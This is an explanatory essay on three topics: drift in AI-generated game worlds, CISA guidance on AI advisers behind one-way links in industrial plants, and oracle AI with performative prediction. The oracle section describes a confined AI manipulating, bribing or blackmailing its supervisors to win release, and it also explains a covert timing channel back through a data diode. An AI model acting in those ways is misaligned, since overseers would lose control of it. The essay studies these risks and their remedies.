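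They first measured image quality on single frames that the model predicted from real earlier frames. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the pixels match, was 29.43 decibels, about the same as a JPEG image at a quality setting of 20 to 30. The frames scored 0.249 on LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network and gives lower scores to closer matches. Over longer stretches, the generated game soon drifts away from the recording, mostly because small differences in movement speed add up. On recordings of human play, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 25.06 decibels for the first frame to 19.02 after three seconds, meaning the squared pixel error grew roughly fourfold. This drop exaggerates the loss of image quality, since a perfectly drawn corridor scores badly if the player stands one step too far to the left.

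The researchers also asked ten people to pick out the real game from pairs of short clips. The raters chose correctly 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, when guessing would give 50%. In 150 further comparisons, the generated clips came from 5 to 10 minutes into play, and the raters were right exactly half the time. The researchers, who knew the system's weaknesses, could often tell the difference after a few seconds of play.

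This is good evidence that the picture stays convincing, but weak evidence that the game stays consistent, because nobody watching a three-second clip can tell whether a monster that died two minutes ago is still dead. GameNGen has no record of the monster either. Health and ammunition totals persist because they are on the screen in every frame. For the rest, Valevski and colleagues think the model has learned rules of thumb, such as inferring from those totals whether the player has already cleared an area. These can be wrong. For example, an enemy may appear if the player keeps firing at nothing, because the agent in the recordings usually fired when enemies were present. Increasing the history from four earlier frames to 64 barely helped, raising the signal-to-noise ratio only from 22.26 to 22.36 decibels.

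### Why errors build up

A simple bound shows what feedback does to errors. Let e(t) be the difference, in arbitrary units, between the history the model reads at step t and the correct one. The next frame has two sources of error. Even with a correct history, the model makes a small new error of at most d. The existing error also changes the model's output, by at most L times its own size. Together these give

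e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + d.

If the error starts at zero, the bound after t steps is d(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). The table uses d = 0.01. The numbers are illustrative and were not measured on any system.

| Design | Bound after 60 steps | If play continues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, L = 1.05 | about 3.5 | grows ever faster |
| Feedback, L = 1 | 0.6 | grows by 0.01 per step |
| Feedback, L = 0.95 | about 0.19 | never exceeds 0.2 |
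| Renderer fed by a separate engine | 0.01 | stays near 0.01 |

At GameNGen's speed, 60 steps take three seconds. The last row has no L because a renderer that draws each frame from the engine's state starts from correct data every time. The bound is a worst case and assumes the same key presses in both games, but real players react to what they see, so a wrong frame can also change what they do next.

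Noise augmentation can be understood as lowering L, because the model learns to produce nearly the same next frame from a damaged history as from a clean one. Valevski and colleagues don't use this bound, but their results with and without noise match what it would predict.

L is not the same for every error, however. No frame of *DOOM* has a grey smear across a wall, so a model can learn to remove one. But a frame with 47 bullets instead of 50 looks normal. A model that removed this difference would also remove the real difference between a player with 47 bullets and a player with 50, and the game could not keep track of ammunition. For errors like this, L must be at least 1 in a faithful game. Drift in the player's position also behaves much like L = 1, because each frame's error in speed adds to the last. Training a model to repair its own errors therefore keeps the picture clean but doesn't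 keep the state of the game correct, which would explain how GameNGen could pass the raters' test after ten minutes and still lose track of its enemies.

### Genie and how long its worlds last

GameNGen imitates one existing game. The newer systems, usually called *world models*, generate an environment from a description or an image and let the user move through it. Early ones easily lost the user's surroundings. Willison (2024) tried Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft*, and found that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground produced a completely new world, since a view of plain sky, for example, contains almost no information about the landscape below.

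Google DeepMind's Genie series has lengthened this memory. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a researcher explains that the model simulates water, light and moving objects itself, "with no game engine running in the background". Genie 2, released in December 2024, could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of the examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds, according to a statement quoted in Game Developer's *Google's latest AI innovation offers a putrid vision of game development*. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a successor that runs in real time at 24 frames a second and stays consistent for a few minutes. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to information from a minute earlier several times a second, Google explains in a passage quoted by PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

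Later accounts gave shorter times. TechSpot reported from a Google talk at the Game Developers Conference that the first release of Genie 3 kept its world consistent for only a few seconds, and a later version for about a minute. Google unveiled Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* gives its limit as two minutes, double that of Genie 3. This implies a one-minute limit for Genie 3, which fits the talk better than the announcement. Users can now type changes to the scene while they explore it, and the model generates sound and dialogue. The same article mentions GWM Worlds 2, from the video company Runway, which also responds to the user and generates sound.

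Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists a few minutes of continuous interaction, but also notes that details and objects can drift, more noticeably in long runs, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. When Google opened Genie 4 to eligible subscribers, it raised the limit on Genie 3 sessions from 60 seconds to three minutes and suggested the older model for longer runs, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available*. The scene can change before a session reaches its limit. A session can also run much longer than the history the model uses, as in GameNGen, which produced convincing pictures after ten minutes with three seconds of history.

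Two minutes is enough for a walk through a landscape but far too short for an adventure in which the player finds a key and reaches the lock half an hour later. Keeping totals on the screen, as GameNGen does, may not help, because Genie 4 often produces legible text only when the text is in the original description of the world.

Google also wants to train robots and software agents in these worlds, and errors in the simulation matter more for training than for play. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly downhill even if it has learned no physics, and that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become good at problems that exist only in the simulation. The worlds could still be used for training, but somebody has to compare them with the real world, because people's opinion of how real they look is not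 enough.

### Giving the facts back to code

A hybrid game can combine generated pictures with a reliable record of the game's state. In the most direct version, an engine records, for example, that a door is shut and the player is two metres away, and an image model draws the scene from that record. Code can then enforce the rules, save the game and give two players the same world. If the model draws the door open by mistake, the player may walk into it, but the door stays shut in the engine's record.

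Using an engine has the same drawbacks here as in the text games. If the model adds a lamp to a table, the player can't pick it up, because the engine has no lamp. The lamp may also look different in every frame. A developer can keep its appearance more consistent by giving the model its own earlier frames, but that brings back the feedback and its L. Errors in appearance can then accumulate again, although they still don't affect the door.

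Valevski and colleagues mention a system by Menapace and others that converts text prompts into game states and then into a three-dimensional representation. A model helps produce the state, but the state exists in explicit form before the picture does, so code could validate it like any other proposal.

Another option is to keep the neural engine and add an explicit memory, such as a map that stores how each place looked and supplies that view when the player returns. A place could then persist after it drops out of the model's history. But if the model draws a bridge with a missing span and the program saves that view, the span will be missing on every later visit. Stored pictures are also harder to check than a list of objects.

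Genie 4 takes a looser approach by pairing the world model with Gemini, Google's family of language models. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that Gemini monitors and steers the scene between the user's inputs. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie receives the steps as text captions while it renders. A developer can read the plan, which is better than having only video. But a plan to put a bottle on a shelf doesn't record whether the bottle got there. A person or another model has to check the frames, and a model may misread them.

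Inc. Russia reports that Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more hybrids, in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulation. How much this helps will depend on what the code does. If it runs during play and stores the game's state, the result is an engine with a neural renderer, but if it only describes the scene to Genie, the state still exists only in the frames.

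### Facts that exist only in the picture

People and programs can still check generated frames as pictures. Google screens all inputs and outputs for safety in Project Genie, its service for exploring these worlds. Checking facts about the game is much harder. In an ordinary game, a developer can read a variable to find out whether a player has the blue key. In a generated game, an image recogniser can look for a key on the screen and give a probable answer. If the key is not on the screen, the only way to find out may be to try the door. A second attempt from the same frames could end differently, because the model picks each frame partly at random.

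Rules have the same problem. Code can't check a proposed change in ammunition against the rule that ammunition rises only when the player picks some up, because the model outputs only a picture with a number in it. A checker could read the number and discard bad frames, but it would be only as reliable as its reading, and it would miss everything off screen. Developers can save the recent frames and resume from them later, but anything no longer in those frames is lost, and they can't correct an individual fact in the file as they could in an ordinary saved game.

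The player's account, purchases and files are outside the generated world, and code can still protect them. If the frames go only to a screen, the game can't change those records, however muddled its own world becomes, but it could if software acted on the frames. In "Rock Paper Scissors", a game in Project Genie's gallery, themed objects fight on a desk while Gemini acts as referee. A verdict that only appears on the screen affects nobody's account. If a platform paid out a prize based on that verdict, the generated picture would control the payment, and a player who disputed the result would have no separate record to appeal to.

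## AI advice for industrial plants that send data out by a one-way link

Nearly all the facts about a waterworks are physical, unlike those of a generated game, which exist only in its pictures. Sensors measure the tanks and valves whether or not a model is running. Engineers call the systems that read the sensors and move the equipment *operational technology*, or OT, as distinct from office information technology. The protected state consists of the measured values, the settings that controllers follow and the permission to change those settings. A wrong setting can injure people, so an owner who wants a model's advice has good reason to send data out to the model and let nothing back in.

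*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, gives official advice for plants with one-way links. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. Following the advice is voluntary.

### Where the models run

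The agencies sort uses of AI by the *Purdue model*, a widely accepted scheme that ranks a plant's equipment by its distance from the physical process.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process or production line | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
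| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including stored readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that help with business processes; analysis of plant and office data together |

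According to CISA, predictive models typically belong at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid language models at lower levels. The agencies are firmer that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, partly because these models can produce plausible but false information.

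Owners commonly put a one-way link between levels 3 and 4. A link there constrains a language model in the office, but not a maintenance model at level 3 or an anomaly detector in a controller, because those are already on the plant side of the link. An owner who says that the plant's AI is behind a one-way link therefore needs to specify which AI is meant.

### Pushing data out

In section 2.4 of the guidance, the agencies encourage *push-based* designs, in which the plant sends data to the model and the model has no persistent access to the plant's network. In section 4.1, they also accept a broker, an intermediary that passes the data on, and suggest sending only the summaries or features the model needs. For data that has to cross into business networks, they recommend "one-way transfer patterns" and audited staging buffers, holding areas where staff can check what is leaving. The aim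 is to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route of attack into the plant.

The guidance's advice to "push" data out leaves room for two-way traffic, because the word only describes which side starts the transfer. When a plant computer opens an ordinary network connection, replies come back over it, and a bug in the software that reads them can let an attacker in. The guidance rules out persistent access but leaves room for temporary access, such as a technician's remote session on one afternoon. A press release from the NSA (2025), one of the agencies involved, recommends pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". The guidance doesn't name a particular device for pushing data or limiting access.

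Sending data out also creates a confidentiality problem, which section 2.2 covers. Network diagrams, equipment lists and safety information stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressures and flow rates are normally useful only briefly, but a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form. The agencies want owners to know where their training data is, who can read or change it, and how AI vendors use it, especially in the cloud or abroad. They also warn that a central collection of plant data can help an attacker plan more precise damage to the equipment. Data sent over a one-way link can add to that collection, although the attacker would still need another route into the plant to carry out the plan.

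### What a data diode guarantees and what it costs

A *data diode* is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The simplest kind is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter only at the plant's end and a receiver only at the other end. Even an attacker who controls every computer outside the plant has no transmitter for sending light back along the cable. A firewall relies on software rules, so a badly written rule or an exploited bug can let traffic in. With a diode, noninterference holds for that link whatever model is running at the far end.

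A one-way link suits a dam, for example. People living downstream need to know how much water the dam is releasing, and the system that controls the floodgates depends on the same measurement. The link lets the public read the measurement without being able to change it.

The first drawback of a one-way link is the loss of acknowledgements. In most network protocols, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats anything that got lost. These protocols fail across a data diode because nothing can come back through it. Manufacturers get round this with a computer at each end. The one inside the plant responds to the plant's database as the receiver normally would, and the one outside rebuilds a copy of the database from what comes through. The inside computer can send everything twice, and the outside one can detect a gap in the numbering, but it can't request the missing data.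 Losing an alarm is more serious than losing a temperature reading, which hardly matters for a maintenance forecast because another reading will follow shortly.

Letting only acknowledgements back through a one-way link reopens the return channel slightly. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump does this, and an attacker who controls the receiving side and already has a decoding program on the sending side can send messages back by delaying some acknowledgements. If the receiving computer answers ten times a second, either at once or after a short pause, each answer carries one bit. A 40-character command, at eight bits per character, needs 320 bits and gets through in 32 seconds.

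The second drawback is the loss of remote control. Nobody outside the plant can adjust a setting, restart a failed controller or log in to investigate a fault. The model can't request more detailed readings from a pump that seems faulty, because it receives only the data the plant is set up to send.

A one-way link also makes the model's results awkward to display. The agencies suggest in section 4.1 that dashboards for monitoring an AI system should ideally appear within the operators' existing screens. If the model runs beyond a diode, its results can't reach those screens through the link. The plant needs either a separate inbound connection, which removes much of the protection the one-way link provides, or a second screen on the outside network, so that the operator reads the advice on one display and types on another.

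### Inbound routes that remain

A diode protects one cable, and plants have other ways in:

- Controllers and operators' computers need software updates, which come from outside. A predictive model inside the plant needs them too.
- An engineer may bring an update in on a USB stick or a laptop. Malicious software can travel with it without touching the diode.
- Equipment makers often want remote access for maintenance. The agencies advise owners to approve any new connection of this kind and route it through the plant's existing buffer network or its *jump host*, a controlled computer that outsiders must log in to first.
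- Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Section 2.3 advises owners to ask whether the vendor can operate on site or without a continuous connection, and to secure the right to switch AI features off.

A diode blocks only one route for attackers if the owner leaves a vendor's connection open. It still protects against faults in the system it connects to, such as a hacked office model sending commands back over the same cable.

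### The operator as a return path

CISA and its partners suggest putting recommendations from AI systems that only advise through the plant's existing *change management*, the procedure by which staff propose, review and record changes. CISA and its partners also expect operators to supply context and catch errors. When the same operators accept the model's advice, they apply it in the plant.

Suppose a model outside the plant, at the receiving end of the one-way link, makes 500 recommendations in a year and 2% of them, or ten, are wrong. If operators accept 90% of the wrong ones, nine errors reach the plant. The link stops none of them, because a person inside the plant enters each change by hand. For *N* recommendations, an error rate *w* and an acceptance rate *a* for wrong advice, the expected number of errors reaching the plant is *N* × *w* × *a*. Halving either rate halves that number.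 A developer can measure *w* by testing the model alone, but measuring *a* requires people to work with the model, including when it is wrong.

The nine errors don't measure the net harm, because operators also make mistakes without a model, and the 490 correct recommendations may prevent many more than nine faults. The calculation shows only that a model behind a diode can affect the plant.

Vendors' descriptions of advisory systems can obscure this distinction. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* promotes a virtual advisor that gives operators troubleshooting help without changing the control logic. The control logic can stay unchanged even if operators follow every suggestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers power-grid operators several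 plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them in full control. An operator who studies the plans does make the decision, but if the model can put any of eight plans at the top of the list and the operator always takes the top one, the model controls three bits per decision.

The one-way link carries the effects of the model's advice back to the model. If an operator slows a pump on that advice, the sensors record the lower flow, and the link sends those readings to the model as its next input. Developers may later retrain the model on those readings, which will not include failures that operators prevented. The same happens with other predictions that change the event they predict.

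### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes acting on a system's wrong advice from overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. The calculation above leaves out the second kind of error, because a fault the system misses produces no recommendation to accept.

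In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 participants handle faults and alarms in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended procedures. The system improved performance and reduced workload. Its effect on operators' awareness of the situation is less clear, since the paper's abstract reports an increase but its introduction warns of a decrease, along with over-reliance. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), on a system built with the same methods, also found better performance and lower workload, and warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance.

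Participants in such simulations are often beginners. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which also simulated a formaldehyde plant, compared four levels of support in groups of 23. Its participants, whose average age was 25, were chemical engineering master's students and some staff who knew the process. An operator with twenty years at one plant may respond differently.

To measure how often people accept wrong advice, researchers have to deliberately give them some. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, gave each of its 35 participants nine correct and three incorrect recommendations. This mix was meant to include enough errors to measure over-reliance without making people stop trusting the system. The incorrect recommendations concerned borderline treatments so that the mistakes would look realistic.

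The largest experiment on work resembling a control room was in nursing. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitor patients remotely. Each participant reviewed vital signs and laboratory results from ten historical cases and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted probability of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

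The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On a measure like this, a drop of 100% means that people can no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger drop means that they worry more about the wrong patients. Participants had handled some of these cases easily without the AI. Further analysis suggests that people could not reliably tell when the model was wrong, not that they were lazy or deliberately left the decision to it.

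Experience gives partial protection against wrong AI advice. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
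|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If operators erred as often as the radiologists did, between five and eight of the ten wrong recommendations in the example would lead to a wrong decision, though the radiologists would have misread some of those images anyway. The invented figure of 90% is therefore somewhat pessimistic. But 30% of the suggestions in the main part of this experiment were wrong, compared with 2% in the example. Operators who see a model fail only ten times a year might check it less carefully than radiologists who could have noticed a dozen mistakes in one sitting.

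The wider evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The radiologists are an exception to this pattern, since they were experts reading mammograms. Plants should not assume that trained operators will accept nearly everything or that training solves the problem.

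It is also unclear how much operators would rely on the advice in an emergency, when alarms leave little time to check it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, reports that some studies found time pressure increases reliance on automation, while others found it reduces reliance.

### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

In the nursing experiment, annotations explaining the AI's prediction made little difference, even when the data they highlighted didn't support it. Rayo attributes this to the prediction itself, a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else on the screen. The agencies recommend that operators ask for AI outputs with clear explanations, but concede that it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for OT.

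Another common design lets the model handle the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on general tasks. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, it was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right. On the questions it got wrong, where the design most needs people's help, the gain was 5.3 points, small enough to be chance, and people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

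Having operators record a diagnosis before they open the model's recommendation looks more promising. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged a classroom scenario before seeing the AI's advice were less easily misled. Recording a diagnosis first would be practical for maintenance planned weeks ahead, but probably not while a tank is overflowing.

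For decisions that must be made quickly, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports a test of a system that continuously supported pilots' own reasoning instead of only presenting a recommendation when something went wrong. When pilots had this support as well as recommendations, they relied on the recommendations less blindly and decided faster. But the benefit was sensitive to the shift from normal flight to an abnormal situation. Control room operators face the same shift when something goes wrong after hours of routine.

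The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval procedures also make it more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, the form itself raises the acceptance rate. An owner can require the same short reason for either decision.

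None of this helps an operator who has no information besides the AI's output. In section 1.3, the agencies suggest training staff to check that output against other sensors, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and against their own senses. An operator who hears a pump running smoothly has reason to question a warning that its bearing is about to fail. The advice sounds sensible, but the guidance includes no measurements of how much it reduces errors.

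### Models inside the controllers

At level 1, some owners give up the one-way property. A controller may have to react in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to send data to an office and wait for someone to read the answer. Some modern controllers therefore run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads or maintaining a safe state. When a controller acts on its model's output, that output directly changes the protected state, and a diode at the edge of the site cannot prevent this.

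The agencies advise owners to limit AI control that has no person involved, and warn in section 4.1 that problems can escalate before operators notice. If a model updates the control logic, they suggest that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state should trigger human intervention.

Suppose an AI model proposes a pump's speed as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, and ordinary code accepts only values from 40 to 70. That reduces 101 possible settings to 31, or about five bits. If the code also limits changes to one point per second, the model has at most three choices at each step (up, down or stay), or about 1.6 bits. A faulty model can still drive the pump from 40% to 70%, but this takes 30 seconds, which gives a separate pressure sensor time to stop the pump or alert an operator.

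As with the sluice gate, whether a setting is safe depends on conditions, in this case whether the outlet valve is open. The code that checks the setting needs to get the valve's position from a source other than the model. If it relies on the model's estimate, one error can make both the advice and the check wrong.

For failures that the limits don't catch, section 2.4 calls for mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control. Under section 3.4, owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI. Under section 4.2, they should also cover AI failures in their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. These procedures are easy to neglect because a model can fail without stopping. If the plant changes its raw material, for instance, the controller may keep producing speeds that look reasonable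 but no longer suit the process. The agencies recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from any person or ordinary machine, so that investigators can trace a bad setting to the model. When an operator types in a model's recommendation, an ordinary log would show only the operator's name, unless the plant also records the recommendation.

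Manual control also depends on operators who still know how to use it. In section 1.3, the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills staff need when the AI fails. If a controller works well for three years, operators have little reason to practise running the pump by hand, so a plant whose fallback is manual control has to schedule that practice while the model is still working.

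## Question-answering systems whose predictions change what happens

A published forecast can change the behaviour of everyone who reads it, including the behaviour it predicts, whereas an operator who follows a model's advice changes one plant. This is a problem for a proposal, older than today's language models, to make a very capable AI safe by restricting it to answering questions.

### Oracles and tools

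Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call this proposal *oracle AI* in *Thinking inside the box*. They had in mind machines that might become far more intelligent than people and might have the wrong goals, and they found that even an oracle would be quite hard to control.

Perfect confinement guarantees that a question-answering system, or oracle, affects the world only through its answers. It can't copy itself to another computer or move a valve. The guarantee doesn't cover what people do after reading an answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that a perfectly confined oracle might still bribe or blackmail its supervisors into releasing it, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release. They mention informal role-playing games in which a person playing the oracle tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often.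 Informal games are weak evidence, but a more capable AI might be more persuasive than the human players were.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in 2012 that people who worried about AI had neglected a different kind of machine, the *tool AI*. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal to maximise. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool gives a person a readable summary of it, with its likely effects and the alternatives. If the request is to prevent human suffering, the calculation might produce one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases, and a person who reads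 both can reject the first.

Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* pairs this view with a reply from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued that AIs that only compute, leaving people to act on the results, would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents. Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, so an owner can easily turn a tool into an agent, as the river authority did by adding a gate flag. The owner has a reason to do so whenever waiting for a person costs money. Gwern's view has held up better so far, since AI companies now run many models as agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

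In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern also lists problems with oracles that remain oracles. Their answers might manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions. They might also change the world in ways that make it easier to predict, a problem that has a simple mathematical form.

### Self-consistent and optimal forecasts

A prediction is *performative* when publishing or using it changes the outcome it describes. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this with a function D. If a model has settings θ and people act on its predictions, D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that results. With ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on an outcome z, the *performative risk* is the average error after people have reacted:

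PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the outcomes the model itself brought about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality nobody can refute using the data it induces. A developer who retrains a stable model on the outcomes it brought about has no reason to change it.

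For a single event, suppose that someone publishes a probability q, and that g(q) is the event's real probability once people have read it. The forecast is *self-consistent* if q = g(q), which is what stability amounts to here. If the event counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the expected squared error is

(q − g(q))² + g(q)(1 − g(q)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the real probability. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and is small when the event is almost sure to happen or almost sure not to. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first term, because rain doesn't depend on forecasts. When the forecast influences g, a forecaster can also lower the error by making the event more certain.

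### A bank run caused by a forecast

Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

| Published forecast | Real chance of failure | First term | Second term | Expected squared error |
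|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 49% | 5% | 0.1936 | 0.0475 | 0.2411 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.2401 | 0.0099 | 0.2500 |
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Both 5% and 99% are self-consistent, but only 99% is performatively optimal. A system that minimises its expected error therefore publishes the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank. Under the logarithmic score, the other common error measure, the expected loss is also lower for the 99% forecast (about 0.06) than for the 5% forecast (about 0.20).

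The system chooses the forecast that makes the outcome more certain, whether the bank fails or survives. If the bank failed only 0.5% of the time without a run, the calm forecast would have an error of about 0.005, and the system would choose it. With a 99% failure rate in a run, the system chooses the harmful forecast whenever the bank's risk of failing without a run is between 1% and 99%.

This can happen without anyone building a model that schemes. A vendor might try out two models for a year, each on 1,000 separate banks of this kind. One model publishes a 5% chance of failure for every bank, about 50 banks fail, and its average squared error is 0.0475. The other publishes 99%, about 990 fail, and its average squared error is 0.0099. The vendor keeps the second model because it is more accurate. A calibration check would not expose the problem, because about 99% of the banks that the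 model rated at 99% did fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives a more general version, in which predictors actively shape the data and their predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Unlike choosing the most accurate model, plain retraining gives a result that depends on the first forecast. A developer who first publishes 30% sees 5% of such banks fail, publishes 5% the next year and stays there, while one who first publishes 60% ends up at 99%. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal one, but researchers often aim for a stable one instead because it is easier to find and certify. Aiming for stability is better for the depositors, provided that the first forecast was low.

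A stable forecast can also be a bad one by the forecaster's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In an invented example, a forecast of 50% gives a start-up a 50% chance of raising money, and each ten-point change in the forecast moves the real chance eight points in the same direction. Retraining always converges on 50%, where the expected squared error is 0.25, the largest possible here. A forecast of 100% raises the real chance to 90%. That forecast is false, but its expected squared error is 0.10, the smallest possible here.

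Other events have no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a second bank has a 60% chance of failing unless a regulator steps in, which it does if the forecast is 50% or higher. Stepping in cuts the chance of failure to 10%. Any forecast of 50% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. Such jumps are common, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Most earlier proofs that retraining reaches a stable model assumed that outcomes change only gradually as the model changes, so they do not apply to either bank.

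### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a worst case in which the oracle maximises reward, at least one of its possible outputs leads to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. Such an oracle always chooses an output that frees it. Their first remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*, changes the circumstances in which the oracle can earn a reward.

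Each time someone asks a question, a random process decides, with a small probability, that nobody will ever read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, E. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives nothing and the operators switch it off before they read the answer. The reward is

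R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative of the squared error is one example. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when there is a reader to manipulate. The answer that earns most is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

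If depositors who see no forecast behave as they do after a low one, the first bank fails with probability 5% in erased episodes, whatever the oracle wrote. An answer o therefore has an expected error of (o − 0.05)² + 0.0475. The oracle minimizes this error by reporting 5%, which gives 0.0475, while a report of 99% would give 0.93. When the operators publish the 5% answer, the depositors stay calm and the forecast is correct here too.

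This good result depends on the bank's strength. If a weaker bank would fail with probability 60% without any forecast, the oracle reports 60%, and publishing that number starts the run. The design removes the reward for causing a failure, but publishing an honest answer can still cause one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scoring rule on a small neural network with 128 hidden units, which predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount, from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of its fixed amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw the prediction, so its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For a company with a fixed amount of 6, the network predicted 6. Publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8, whereas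 a published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The experiment confirms what the mathematics implies about the reward, but it can't show how a capable system would behave, since this network could not have manipulated anybody.

The practical objections concern the unread episodes:

- *They are rare.* If operators erase 1% of answers and the oracle needs 500 scored answers to learn a subject, they have to ask 50,000 questions. More erasures speed up the learning, but people then go without more of the answers they asked for.
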